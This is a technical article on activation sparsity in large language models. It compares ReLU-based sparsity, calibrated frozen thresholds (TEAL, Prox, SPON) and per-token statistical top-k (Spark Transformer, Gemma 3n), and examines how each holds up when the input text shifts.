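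A deployed model with frozen weights also has no equivalent of homeostatic plasticity, which leaves a fly with fewer sodium channels after its Kenyon cells have been overactive for a day. The closest thing is the load feedback that developers use to balance the routers of some mixture-of-experts models, but that operates during training. Because the deployed model's weights don't change, if Finnish text raises a layer's active fraction on the first day, the same text will raise it by the same amount a month later. Engineers can therefore measure the change before deployment by running a sample of the new text through the model.

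## Models whose activation function makes the zeros: Nemotron-H and other ReLU models

The zeros in these models come from ReLU or from squared ReLU, written ReLU², which also squares the positive values:

$$\text{ReLU}^2(a) = \max(0, a)^2.$$

ReLU and ReLU² set the same units to zero. For the pre-activations (2,1,−1,−3), ReLU gives (2,1,0,0) and ReLU² gives (4,1,0,0). Half the units are active in both cases, but squaring raises the largest entry's share of the energy (the sum of squares) from 80% to 94%. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below count exact zeros, so the active fraction is the share of units above zero.

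The trained weights and the input together determine how many pre-activations are negative, and both functions turn those into zeros. Neither function has a target number of zeros, and nothing in the deployed layer corrects the number if it drifts.

### Sparsity without a sparsity objective

About half the ReLU units in a randomly initialized network are active, because its pre-activations are positive about as often as they are negative. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, tracked this share in T5-Base, a Google language model, as it learned to fill in missing stretches of web text. Although the training objective did not reward zeros, the active share had fallen to an average of 2.7% by the end of training, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

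To find the cause of sparsity, Li and colleagues trained image models on random labels, on images made of random pixels, and on an endless supply of random image-label pairs. Sparsity emerged in all three cases. With entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active. They tentatively attribute sparsity to the training process itself, and they show for a simplified network that the first training steps lower activations.

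Each of these experiments trained a new model on the altered data, so none of them tests distribution shift. They show that many kinds of training data lead to sparse networks, but they provide little evidence about how a network trained on ordinary images responds to random ones. Li and colleagues also found that T5's sparsity on its training data closely matched its sparsity on evaluation data in every layer, but the evaluation data contained new examples of the same kind of text.

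The low average came from different units being active on different tokens, not from a fixed group of busy units. Over 409,600 token positions, 93.5% of the units in T5's first layer were active less than 10% of the time, and every unit was active at least once. Li and colleagues also built a variant that keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token. Unlike an ordinary ReLU layer, this variant caps the number of active units on any input. It also made models less sensitive to corrupted inputs.

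### Why most later models use smoother functions

Most later developers chose gated layers with SiLU or GELU, which give slightly better results. When Cetin and colleagues trained two otherwise identical 1.5-billion-parameter models, the SiLU version averaged 47.1% on seven tasks and the ReLU version 46.4%. All 5,632 units per layer were non-zero with SiLU, compared with 911 with ReLU. The ReLU version was gated too, so gating itself doesn't remove the zeros. Developers who didn't plan to use the zeros had little reason to give up the extra accuracy.

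SiLU does not consistently outperform ReLU. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of ReLU and SiLU models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. At the largest size, the ReLU model scored higher than the SiLU model on commonsense reasoning (60.0% against 59.6%) but lower on reading comprehension (53.2% against 54.8%).

Models with smooth activation functions still have many activations close to zero. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that ignoring the weakest units in Llama 2 has a negligible effect on performance until more than about 70% of units are ignored. Methods such as TEAL and Prox use this to add zeros after training, but they need a threshold.

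The two kinds of model also respond differently to more training. Luo and colleagues count a unit as active if its contribution exceeds a cut-off for its layer, and they choose the cut-offs so that skipping all other units raises the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1%. With $D$ for the amount of training data, the active fractions follow

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = A_0 + e^{\,b - cD^{\alpha}}, \qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}},$$

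where $A_0$ is the limit for unlimited data and Luo and colleagues fit all the constants separately for each model. ReLU models thus become sparser with more data and SiLU models become denser. The active fraction also keeps changing after the prediction error has nearly levelled off, so a measurement on an early version of a model may not hold for the released one.

Their 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model has a fitted limit of 6.48% active units. This is close to the Nemotron-H figure below, but the two were measured differently. In their 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the cut-off gave an active fraction 61% lower than counting exact zeros did.

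### Nemotron-H on web text

NVIDIA's open-weight model Nemotron-H-8B uses ReLU². Of its 52 blocks, 24 are feed-forward blocks with 21,504 units each, 4 use attention, and 24 use Mamba, which keeps a running summary of earlier text instead of attending to every earlier token. *BitSparse* describes a way to save memory in training by storing only the non-zero activations, so the amount saved depends on how many there are.

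Nemotron-H was run on 256 one-sequence batches of 4,096 tokens from the validation set of FineWeb, a large collection of filtered English web pages. Averaged over all feed-forward layers, 92.73% of the activations were zero. In the densest batch, 91.76% were zero.

The active fraction rose by 0.97 percentage points, from 7.27% to 8.24%. Because most units are zero in both cases, this small difference means 13% more active units, or about 1,770 per layer instead of 1,560. The effect on memory is modest. *BitSparse* estimates that the feed-forward activations for 4,096 tokens take up 3.94 GiB uncompressed, 0.53 GiB compressed at the average sparsity, and 0.57 GiB compressed at the lowest sparsity.

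Some individual layers varied much more. *BitSparse* gives figures for seven of them, converted here from zeros to active units:

| Layer | Mean active fraction | Highest in any batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82% | 3.27% | 1.16 |
| 3 | 6.65% | 7.65% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 4.10% | 4.57% | 1.11 |
| 27 | 13.51% | 15.92% | 1.18 |
| 32 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 1.16 |
| 47 | 3.84% | 6.17% | 1.61 |
| 51 | 6.43% | 12.11% | 1.88 |
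| All feed-forward layers | 7.27% | 8.24% | 1.13 |

In layer 51, near the output, one batch had almost twice the usual number of active units. If pre-activations were normally distributed with a fixed mean, their standard deviation would have to grow by 30% to produce this rise, but by only about 5% to produce the change in the average over all layers. Real pre-activations may not be normal, but the comparison shows that averaging over layers can hide a large change in one layer, even on ordinary web text.

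The batches also differ by more than chance would explain. If tokens varied independently, the average active fraction over 4,096 tokens would have 1/64 the standard deviation of single tokens. The densest of the 256 batches is 0.97 percentage points above the mean, which would then require a standard deviation of about 22 points among single tokens. That is implausible when the average is 7%. More likely, some stretches of web text activate more units throughout.

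*BitSparse* also tracks sparsity during the training of Modded-NanoGPT, a transformer with 162 million parameters, measuring it every 300 steps on the same 1,024 sequences from FineWeb. The share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82%. Because the text never changed, the whole increase came from changes in the weights. In deployment, the text changes while the weights stay fixed.

### Uneven tokens under an L1 penalty

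Batch averages leave open how much single tokens vary. Cetin and colleagues give more detail on this, in models that they trained to be very sparse. Their penalty on activity, known as an L1 penalty, is proportional to the average absolute activation:

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{LMN} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big| z^{(l)}_{m,n} \big|.$$

Here $z^{(l)}_{m,n}$ is the intermediate activation of unit $n$ in layer $l$ for token $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-5}$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 29 active units, and mean accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. Cetin and colleagues describe performance as essentially unchanged up to $3 \times 10^{-5}$, but one of their tables lists a mean accuracy of 44.8% at that level.

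The penalty applies to the average over all tokens and layers, so sparsity can vary from token to token. Training can silence units on predictable tokens and keep many active where they improve the prediction. The penalty applies only during training.

Even during training, $\lambda$ alone doesn't determine sparsity. In one run, Cetin and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then increased it gradually over the next 5,000. Although the final $\lambda$ was fifteen times larger than their recommended value, the model ended with 108 active units per layer instead of 29.

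The remaining activity is uneven across layers. In the model that averaged 29 active units, the first two layers were the least active and the count peaked around layer 6. Without the penalty, the count peaked around layer 13. With the strongest penalty, it peaked twice, near the second layer and in the last. Counts within a layer also vary widely by token and position, as described in the first section.

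This unevenness is compatible with the steady batches of Nemotron-H, although the two models are too different for the numbers to carry over. If $p_v$ is the share of token $v$ in a text and $A_v$ is the average active fraction when that token occurs, the average for the whole text is

$$\bar{A} = \sum_v p_v A_v.$$

Even when the $A_v$ differ widely, $\bar{A}$ changes little between batches that contain a similar mix of tokens. Long samples of web text usually have similar mixes. In the *BitSparse* test, every sequence also had the same length, which removed differences due to position.

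A new kind of text can change $\bar{A}$ in two ways. First, it can change the mix of tokens. Suppose that 90% of tokens in web text each activate 7% of units and the other 10% each activate 15%, for an average of 7.8%. In a chemistry paper where the second group makes up 40% of tokens, the average rises to 10.2% even if each token activates the same share of units as before. An engineer could predict this change by counting tokens. Second, the $A_v$ may change, because a familiar word may activate more or fewer units in an unfamiliar context. An engineer could find this out only by running the model on the new text.

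Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that $A_v$ depends more on the token than on the model. They measured the average active fraction for 71,549 vocabulary tokens, and most tokens had similar values in models of different sizes. They did not compare the same token across different kinds of text.

Dead units are another possible source of change. Cetin and colleagues use the term for units that stay inactive through a whole training step of about a million tokens. With the recommended penalty, over 30% of units in an average layer were dead, but text unlike the training data might still activate some of them. If it activated 2% of the roughly 1,690 dead units in a layer of 5,632, the number of active units would rise by 34, more than doubling the average of 29. This is a possibility, not an observed result. Developers could avoid the problem by slightly resetting the weights of dead units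 after every training step, which nearly eliminated dead units and left the average at 29.

### Estimates in the software that skips zeros

Software that exploits the zeros in a ReLU model may still depend on a sample of text, even though the model produces those zeros without a calibration set. Some systems save time by predicting which units will be zero before computing them. *ProSparse* (2024), which converts existing models to ReLU, trained a small network for each layer to make these predictions. It used about 400,000 pairs of layer inputs and activations, with 95% for training and the rest for testing.

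For a 7-billion-parameter model converted from Llama 2, the predictors found 93.46% of the active units, and generation was 4.44 times as fast as with a dense version. The system skips the active units that the predictors miss, which alters the output. If unfamiliar text activated different units, the predictors could miss more of them even if the number of active units stayed the same. The test on the remaining 5% of pairs cannot detect this, because those pairs came from the same collection as the rest.

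Storage formats depend on a similar estimate. For fast inference, one version of Cetin and colleagues' software divides each layer into groups of 256 units and reserves 32 slots per group for active units. Their recommended model has 22 groups per layer, and an average token needs one or two slots in each. That leaves a wide margin, but developers can estimate the largest number of active units in any group only from the text they have tried.

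### Code and other kinds of text

*ProSparse* offers the most direct comparison between kinds of text. Its method replaces a model's activation function with ReLU and continues training with an L1 penalty that grows in stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of zeros to 88–89%, compared with about 66% from replacing the function alone. Sparsity was higher on more formatted instruction datasets, which Luo and colleagues describe as code and multiple-choice questions. A plausible reason is that rigid formats make many tokens easy to predict, and such tokens activated few units in Cetin and colleagues' model.

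The active fraction of a ReLU model therefore depends on the kind of text. But the *ProSparse* training data included source code and multiple-choice questions, so the comparison is between kinds of text the model was trained on. It is weak evidence about a language or format that the model has rarely seen, where tokens may be harder to predict and the active fraction could change in the opposite direction.

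*BitSparse* found stable sparsity in one Nemotron model across 256 batches of web pages, but it doesn't show whether sparsity would stay stable on code, other languages or newer models in the family. The researchers point out that their lowest values apply only to the batches they tested and set no limit for other inputs. Because the weights are open, anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the same test on Finnish or Python, with sequences of equal length and separate results for each layer. The layers near the output would be the most important to check, since layer 51 came close to doubling its active fraction on web pages alone.

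## Thresholds calibrated once and then frozen: TEAL and Prox

SwiGLU layers, the gated feed-forward layers that use SiLU, almost never output an exact zero. The easiest way to create zeros in them requires no retraining. Engineers measure the magnitudes of the activations on a calibration set and choose a threshold at the percentile that matches the desired share of zeros, such as the 70th percentile for 70% zeros. During use, the software sets every activation with a magnitude below that threshold to zero.

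A frozen threshold produces the target sparsity on the calibration set by construction, but on other text it does so only if activation magnitudes are distributed similarly. The same reasoning applies to some attention methods and sparse autoencoders, which also use frozen thresholds.

### TEAL

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to a whole model with a method they call TEAL. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, they define the threshold $t_p$ for a target sparsity $p$ by

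$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(|x_i| \le t_p) = p,$$

and estimate the probabilities from the model's activations on generic text. The average runs over all entries, so one cut-off serves the whole vector. An entry that is usually large passes it on most tokens, and one that is usually small seldom does. Nothing in the definition fixes the number of zeros for a single token.

Each transformer block has seven weight matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward layer. TEAL applies a threshold to the vector that enters each matrix, setting entries whose magnitude falls below it to zero. The software can then skip the matching columns of weights, which saves time because generating one token at a time is limited mainly by how fast the weights can be fetched from memory.

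Some matrices tolerate zeros better than others. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors entering the attention and feed-forward parts had roughly bell-shaped distributions. The intermediate vector had a sharper peak at zero and longer tails, close to a Laplace distribution. According to a calculation in *Prox*, removing the smallest 70% of entries leaves 87.9% of the energy if the entries follow a Laplace distribution, but only 78.3% if they follow a normal one.

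TEAL therefore gives each matrix its own sparsity target. The search for these targets starts with no zeros in a block. At each step, it tests an increase in sparsity for each matrix separately and keeps the one that changes the block's output least. It stops when the block reaches the overall target, which is the same for every block. With ten samples of 2,048 tokens, the search takes less than an hour on one graphics processor for Llama-3-8B. The calibration text so influences both the thresholds and how TEAL distributes zeros among the matrices.

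The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, along with generation speed on an NVIDIA A6000.

| Sparsity across the model | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-70B accuracy | Llama-3-8B tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 80.4% | 45.3 |
| 25% | 67.7% | 80.2% | 55.4 |
| 40% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.9 |
| 65% | 52.6% | 73.1% | – |

On benchmarks that score a given text, Liu and colleagues applied the thresholds only to the second half of the text. Zeroing activations on the first few tokens did much more damage than zeroing them on later tokens, because later tokens attend disproportionately to the first few. Thresholding all but those first few tokens gave almost the same results as thresholding only the second half.

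CATS, a slightly earlier method, thresholds only the gate vector. It computes every gate, then skips the parts of the other two feed-forward matrices that correspond to small gate values. Because attention and the gate matrix stay dense, CATS has to skip much more of those two matrices to match TEAL's overall sparsity. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 40% sparsity across Llama-2-7B required CATS to zero 89.7% of the intermediate vector. Perplexity rose from 5.07 to 43.8 with CATS and to 5.22 with TEAL. A threshold that far into the tail would also be more sensitive to drift.

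### Prox

TEAL thresholds a feed-forward layer twice, first at its input $x$ and then at the intermediate vector $z$. Thresholding $x$ already distorts $z$, so the errors build up. Ideally, Prox would select units by the exact size of their entries in $z$, the vector that tolerates zeros best. Keeping only the largest 30% of those entries raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models tested. But computing $z$ takes two-thirds of the layer's work, which would use up most of the saving.

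Prox therefore makes a cheap estimate of $z$, uses it only to choose units, and computes the chosen units exactly. For each token, a layer goes through four steps:

1. Zero the entries of $x$ that are smaller than a first frozen threshold.
2. Multiply the remaining entries by compressed copies of $W_u$ and $W_g$, with four bits per weight, to get an estimate $\tilde z$.
3. Select the units for which $|\tilde z_j|$ reaches a second frozen threshold.
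4. Compute the selected units from the full input and the original weights, and skip all the others.

The estimate only has to rank the units roughly correctly. Over 512 tokens in Qwen3-8B, the units it selected overlapped by 82% on average with those selected using the exact values. Step 4 is still essential, because feeding the estimated values straight into the last matrix lowered that model's benchmark accuracy by 24.3 points at 70% sparsity.

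"70% sparsity" has a particular meaning here. It is the share of the layer's computation that Prox saves, after subtracting the cost of the estimate:

$$e = s_2 - \tfrac{2}{9}(1 - s_1).$$

Here $s_1$ is the share of zeros in the input after step 1, and $s_2$ is the share of units that step 4 skips. The formula assumes that multiplying by compressed weights takes a third as much computation as multiplying by the original weights. For a target of 70%, Prox sets $s_1$ to 70% and $s_2$ to 76.7%. Choosing which units to skip takes the equivalent of 6.7% of the layer's computation.

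At that target, Prox averaged 65.2% accuracy across ten models and TEAL averaged 57.4%, compared with 71.6% for the dense models. Generation on an A6000 was 1.51 to 1.99 times as fast as with the dense models at 60–70% sparsity. But the compressed copies increase weight memory by about 12%, and the current software handles only one request at a time.

### Realised sparsity on five benchmarks

Prox calibrated its thresholds for each model and target on ten sequences of 2,048 tokens from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. It calibrated the layers from first to last with the thresholds already active in all earlier layers, rather than calibrating every layer on the dense model, because zeros in early layers change the inputs of later ones.

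They then froze the thresholds and counted zeros on 100 examples from each of five English benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag of passages for which the model must identify the most likely continuation, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge of school science questions, and PIQA of questions about everyday physical tasks. The table gives the average over the ten models, and its last column shows the gap as extra computation relative to the target.

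| Target sparsity | Realised sparsity | Gap in percentage points | Extra feed-forward computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.71% | 1.29 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 48.74% | 1.26 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 58.44% | 1.56 | 3.9% |
| 70% | 68.33% | 1.67 | 5.6% |

All four gaps have the same sign, which suggests that activations were slightly larger on the benchmarks than on Alpaca. A simple model shows how much larger they would have to be. If the intermediate activations follow a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, the share above a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/b}$. Suppose a developer freezes the threshold at the point where a share $A_0$ of the units is active, and new text multiplies the scale by $c$. The active share becomes

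$$A = A_0^{1/c}.$$

With the 70% target, $A_0$ is 23.3%. If activations were only 5% larger, the active share would rise to 25.0%, enough to account for the whole 1.67-point gap. It would rise to 32.6% if they were 30% larger and fall to 16.2% if they were 20% smaller.

*Prox* concludes that the thresholds preserve the intended amount of computation reasonably well, but warns that realised sparsities "can differ from their calibration targets under a new input distribution". The five benchmarks are a fairly mild shift because, like the Alpaca instructions, they are in English and cover general topics. *Prox* also tested accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did not measure sparsity on it, or on source code or text in other languages.

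The developers pooled the counts from all five benchmarks before averaging over models, so larger gaps could also have cancelled out. They didn't report a measurement on Alpaca text that wasn't used for calibration, so part of the gap may come from calibrating on only ten sequences rather than from the difference between instructions and benchmark questions.

### What drift costs

If drift makes a frozen threshold remove too few activations, the model runs more slowly. In TEAL's results, going from 50% to 40% sparsity slows Llama-3-8B from 73.9 to 64.2 tokens per second, a loss of 13%.

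If a frozen threshold removes too many activations, accuracy falls, and it falls increasingly fast as sparsity rises. Llama-3-8B loses 2.8 points of accuracy between 40% and 50% sparsity, and another 10.8 points between 50% and 65%. The loss is also harder to notice because the extra zeros make generation faster, so an operator who monitors only speed would see an improvement.

But these accuracy figures come from raising the thresholds on the same text, so they may overstate the damage from drift. When a layer's activations shrink, the layer also adds less to the hidden state, so losing part of its contribution probably matters less. In *Prox*, thresholds worked better than zeroing a fixed number of activations per token, which fits this explanation because thresholds zero more activations in tokens whose activations are small.

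### How much sparsity a model tolerates

Accuracy can change even if the realised sparsity stays on target, because zeroing activations hurts some tasks more than others. Szatkowski and colleagues measured this using critical sparsity, the highest share of activations that can be zeroed while the model keeps at least 99% of its dense accuracy.

They created the zeros with a rule they call top-p, which keeps a vector's largest entries up to a fraction $p$ of its total and sets the rest to zero. They used the same $p$ in every layer, tried a range of values, and recorded the average share of zeros and the accuracy on nine benchmarks. This required no calibration text. The table gives some of their results, and "tuned" marks models that had further training to follow instructions.

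| Model | Intermediate vector | Intermediate vector, tuned model | Gate vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 78.8% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 58.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% | 17.2% |
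| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 59.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 68.8% | 40.2% |

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, though the Qwen2.5 series is irregular. The low values for the gate vector help explain why CATS deteriorates so early.

Tolerance also varied by task, with no clear pattern except that easier tasks tended to allow more zeros. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that fills in a whole text over several passes, the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun references, and 83% on PIQA. A threshold that produced exactly 70% zeros on both would be safe for PIQA but too aggressive for WinoGrande. Some of the variation may be noise, since a 1% margin is narrow for a single benchmark.

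Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that methods for creating zeros should not use calibration data. Their own rule only partly achieves this. It needs no activation statistics, but someone still has to choose $p$, and a value that is safe for PIQA may not be safe for WinoGrande.

### Cut-offs relative to each vector

A relative rule such as top-p drifts for different reasons than a frozen cut-off does. For the vector (5,4,3,2,2,1,1,1,1,0), a frozen cut-off of 2.5 keeps three entries. Top-p with $p = 0.5$ also keeps three, because the three largest entries add up to 12 out of a total of 20. Max-p, another relative rule, keeps every entry that is at least a given fraction of the largest, and with a fraction of one half it keeps three as well. Top-k keeps the $k$ largest entries. The table shows how many entries each rule keeps when the vector changes.

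| Vector | Frozen cut-off of 2.5 | Top-p, half the total | Max-p, half the largest | Top-k, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All entries doubled | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest entry raised from 5 to 50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ten entries of 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 |

Doubling the vector changes the result only for the frozen cut-off. The relative rules depend on the vector's shape, so rescaling doesn't change their result, but an outlier changes it a lot. The frozen cut-off also depends on shape. In the last row, it removes all ten equal entries because each is just below 2.5, although together they are as large as the original vector.

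Top-k zeroes the same number of activations for every input. *ActTail* uses it for that reason, and sets the number of zeros for each matrix from a statistic of the trained weights instead of from calibration text. However, fixing the number of zeros doesn't guarantee that quality stays the same. The perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose from 5.11 to 5.86 at 60% sparsity and to 28.43 at 80%.

The third row of the table corresponds to a massive activation. Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in a few layers, particularly in the gate vectors of Gemma 3 27B, and attributed it to massive activations. One entry can make up so much of the total that top-p discards nearly all the others. Even at $p = 1$, which should keep every non-zero entry, some may count as zeros because limited numerical precision loses them next to the outlier.

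They add that rules and thresholds fitted to massive activations "might be highly unstable upon encountering out-of-distribution data". They did not test this, but the example shows how it could happen with top-p. If an outlier is 50 on calibration text but 5 on unfamiliar text, the number of active units triples.

This problem affects a percentile threshold less, because one outlier among thousands of entries hardly moves a percentile. But normalisation could bring the problem back. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which 4,095 have size 1 and one has size 200. Its root mean square is about 3.3, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.3. If the outlier disappears on unfamiliar text, RMSNorm leaves them at about 1. A fixed cut-off between 0.3 and 1 would then remove none of the entries, where before it removed nearly all of them.

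### How zeroing activations shifts later ones

A frozen threshold can also cause a distribution shift. Zeroing an activation slightly changes the layer's output, which affects the input to every later layer. Even on familiar text, a deep layer may receive hidden states unlike those it received in training. Prox calibrates the layers in order, which fits the later thresholds to the altered hidden states but doesn't restore the original ones.

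Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, tried to restore them in part. Their method, SPON, adds a fixed vector $\alpha$ to the thresholded input of a weight matrix:

$$y = W S(x) + W\alpha,$$

where $S(x)$ is $x$ with its small entries set to zero. Because $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the input, engineers can compute $W\alpha$ once and store it as an ordinary offset. In Llama3-8B at 50% sparsity, generation ran at 64.1 tokens per second with SPON and 64.3 without it. The name is short for "spontaneous neurons" and refers to the baseline firing of biological neurons in the absence of a stimulus.

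To find $\alpha$, Xu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only these vectors to bring the sparse model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the dense model's on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their analysis of the last layer shows that this training pushes $W\alpha$ towards the average of what zeroing removes, with most weight on the directions that affect the model's predictions.

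The stated motivation for the method is that few units stay active on every token of a long sequence, so the sparse model has no stable reference point. This is weak evidence of a problem, because few units would stay active throughout even if the zeros were harmless. If each token switched off a random 10% of units, only about 0.5% would remain active on all of 50 tokens.

Comparing the hidden states gives more direct evidence. On 50 prompts from the WikiText test set, the average distance between the hidden states of the sparse and dense versions of Llama3-8B was 8.69 with TEAL's thresholds alone and 8.21 with SPON, a reduction of less than 6%. Xu and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Corresponding layers reached over 95% similarity to the dense model with SPON and often less with TEAL. CKA can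 be high even though most of the distance remains, because it ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale.

The accuracy results point the same way. The table averages six question-answering benchmarks at 50% sparsity.

| Model | Dense | TEAL | TEAL with SPON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 55.3% | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.9% | 47.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 54.8% |

SPON recovered between 4% and 17% of the accuracy lost to the zeros. On medical questions, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B did slightly worse with SPON. The losses also differed greatly by task. TEAL lowered Llama3-8B's score by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but by only 3.4 points on mathematics questions. These tests were harsher than TEAL's own because Xu and colleagues thresholded every token, including the sensitive first ones.

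A likely reason for the modest recovery is that a fixed offset can correct only the average error. The error from setting activations to zero differs from token to token, and much of it may cancel out in the average because the activations centre on zero. The benefit grew with sparsity. At 60% sparsity, SPON lowered the perplexity of Llama3-8B from 11.62 to 9.63, compared with 6.75 for the dense model.

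The offset also depends on its calibration text. Xu and colleagues repeated the training on C4, a large collection of web pages, and measured perplexity on WikiText at 50% sparsity. For Llama3-8B, perplexity was 8.34 with TEAL alone, 7.83 with an offset trained on WikiText and 7.95 with one trained on C4, so switching to C4 removed about a quarter of the improvement. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding values were 6.00, 5.86 and 5.94, so the switch removed more than half of a smaller improvement.

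## A threshold recomputed for every token: Gemma 3n

With a frozen threshold, the active fraction can drift because activations may be larger or smaller on new text than on the calibration set. Statistical top-k, a rule developed by Google researchers, instead calculates a new threshold for every token from that token's own pre-activations. Google's Gemma 3n models for phones and other personal devices have a setting that matches this rule. The threshold rises and falls with the overall size of the pre-activations, so the active fraction depends on the shape of their distribution but not on their size.

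### From a target share to a cut-off

You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, set out to keep roughly the $k$ largest of the $d$ pre-activations in each feed-forward layer and set the rest to zero. Finding exactly the $k$ largest requires sorting, which is slow on the chips that train large models. With a standard approximate routine, training ran more than ten times slower, even when the routine had to find only half of the largest entries. They therefore estimate the cut-off from two statistics:

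$$\theta(x,k) = m + s\,Q\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right).$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $Q(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For 8% active units the multiplier $Q(0.92)$ is about 1.41, and for 5% it is 1.645. Calculating $m$ and $s$ takes about as much computation as LayerNorm, which uses the same two statistics.

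The layer then keeps only the excess over the cut-off:

$$\text{output}_i = \max(0,\; x_i - \theta).$$

Suppose the pre-activations are (4,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) and the target is one active unit in eight. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.31 and the multiplier is 1.15, so the cut-off is about 2.51. Only the first entry exceeds the cut-off, and its output is 4 − 2.51 = 1.49. For (3,3,3,3,3,0,0,0), the cut-off is 3.66, and no entry exceeds it.

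Keeping only the excess over the cut-off, instead of the full value, makes the output change smoothly. An entry just above the cut-off contributes almost nothing, so removing it with a slightly higher cut-off makes little difference. You et al. chose this form because it helps training, but it should also reduce the effect of small errors in the cut-off during inference.

To save computation, they also changed the feed-forward layer. It splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses only the first to decide which units are active:

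$$z = \text{GELU}\big(\text{StatTop}_k(W_g x_1)\big) \odot (W_u x_2).$$

GELU maps zero to zero, so every unit below the cut-off outputs exactly zero and the computer can skip it. With 8% of units active, the layer needs about 3.2 times less arithmetic. Splitting the inputs also helped quality. When You and colleagues applied statistical top-k to Gemma 2's ordinary gated layers and attention without the split, the training loss was noticeably higher, and the gap grew during training.

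### What the theorem guarantees

You and colleagues prove that the number of active units is close to $k$ if the entries of $x$ are independent draws from one normal distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and provided that $d$ is at least 2 and at least $\log(6/\delta)$,

$$\frac{|\text{number active} - k|}{d} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(6/\delta)}{d}}\left(1 + \sqrt{-2\log\min\Big\{\frac{k}{d},\,1-\frac{k}{d}\Big\}}\right).$$

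The error shrinks as the layer gets wider, but the bound is loose at realistic widths. The test model has 13,824 units per layer and a target of 1,106 active units, or 8%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.24, so the theorem guarantees only that between 0% and 32% of units are active. If the entries really are independent and normal, the typical error is far smaller, about 0.15 percentage points or 20 units.

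The assumption is therefore a bigger concern than the bound. It holds for a layer with fresh random weights, but the units in a trained layer have learned related weights and all respond to the same input, so their pre-activations may not be independent or normal. In practice, a histogram of one token's pre-activations needs to look like a bell curve, particularly in the upper tail, where the cut-off lies.

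### A Gemma 2 model with 8% of its units active

Chong You and colleagues tested a variant of Gemma-2 2B, an open-weight Google model with 26 layers, trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text. They trained the variant from scratch with the same data and procedure but with the cut-off in place, whereas TEAL and Prox add zeros to a finished model. The variant scored 0.9% lower than the original on benchmarks, in relative terms. With 4,096-token prompts on a four-core processor, the time to generate a token fell from 141 to 86 milliseconds.

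The active fraction began near 8%, as the theorem predicts for random weights, and stayed close to that until training ended at 480,000 steps. In ReLU models, by contrast, the active fraction can change a great deal during training, as it did in Modded-NanoGPT. Distribution shift alters the inputs rather than the weights, but like training, it changes the mean and spread of the pre-activations, which the moving cut-off corrects for. The steady fraction during training is therefore some evidence that the rule would also keep the fraction stable on unfamiliar text.

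Direct evidence from evaluation is very limited. *Spark Transformer* (You et al.) reports comparable sparsity at test time, but its feed-forward measurements cover only the 5th, 10th and 15th tokens generated after the one-word prompt "test". The model also uses a version of the rule in attention, so that each token attends to at most about 256 earlier ones, and the paper reports measurements of this at the 512th, 1,024th and 2,048th tokens of a prompt. Measurements at three generated tokens can reveal a gross failure, but not how the active fraction varies across topics, languages or formats.

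They examined the shape of the distribution on another text, the first 1,000 tokens of an essay from Paul Graham's website. They plotted the feed-forward pre-activations in four of the 26 layers, at the marker that opens the text and at the last token. A normal curve fitted them closely. The cut-off from the fitted curve was also close to the one that would leave exactly the target share active.

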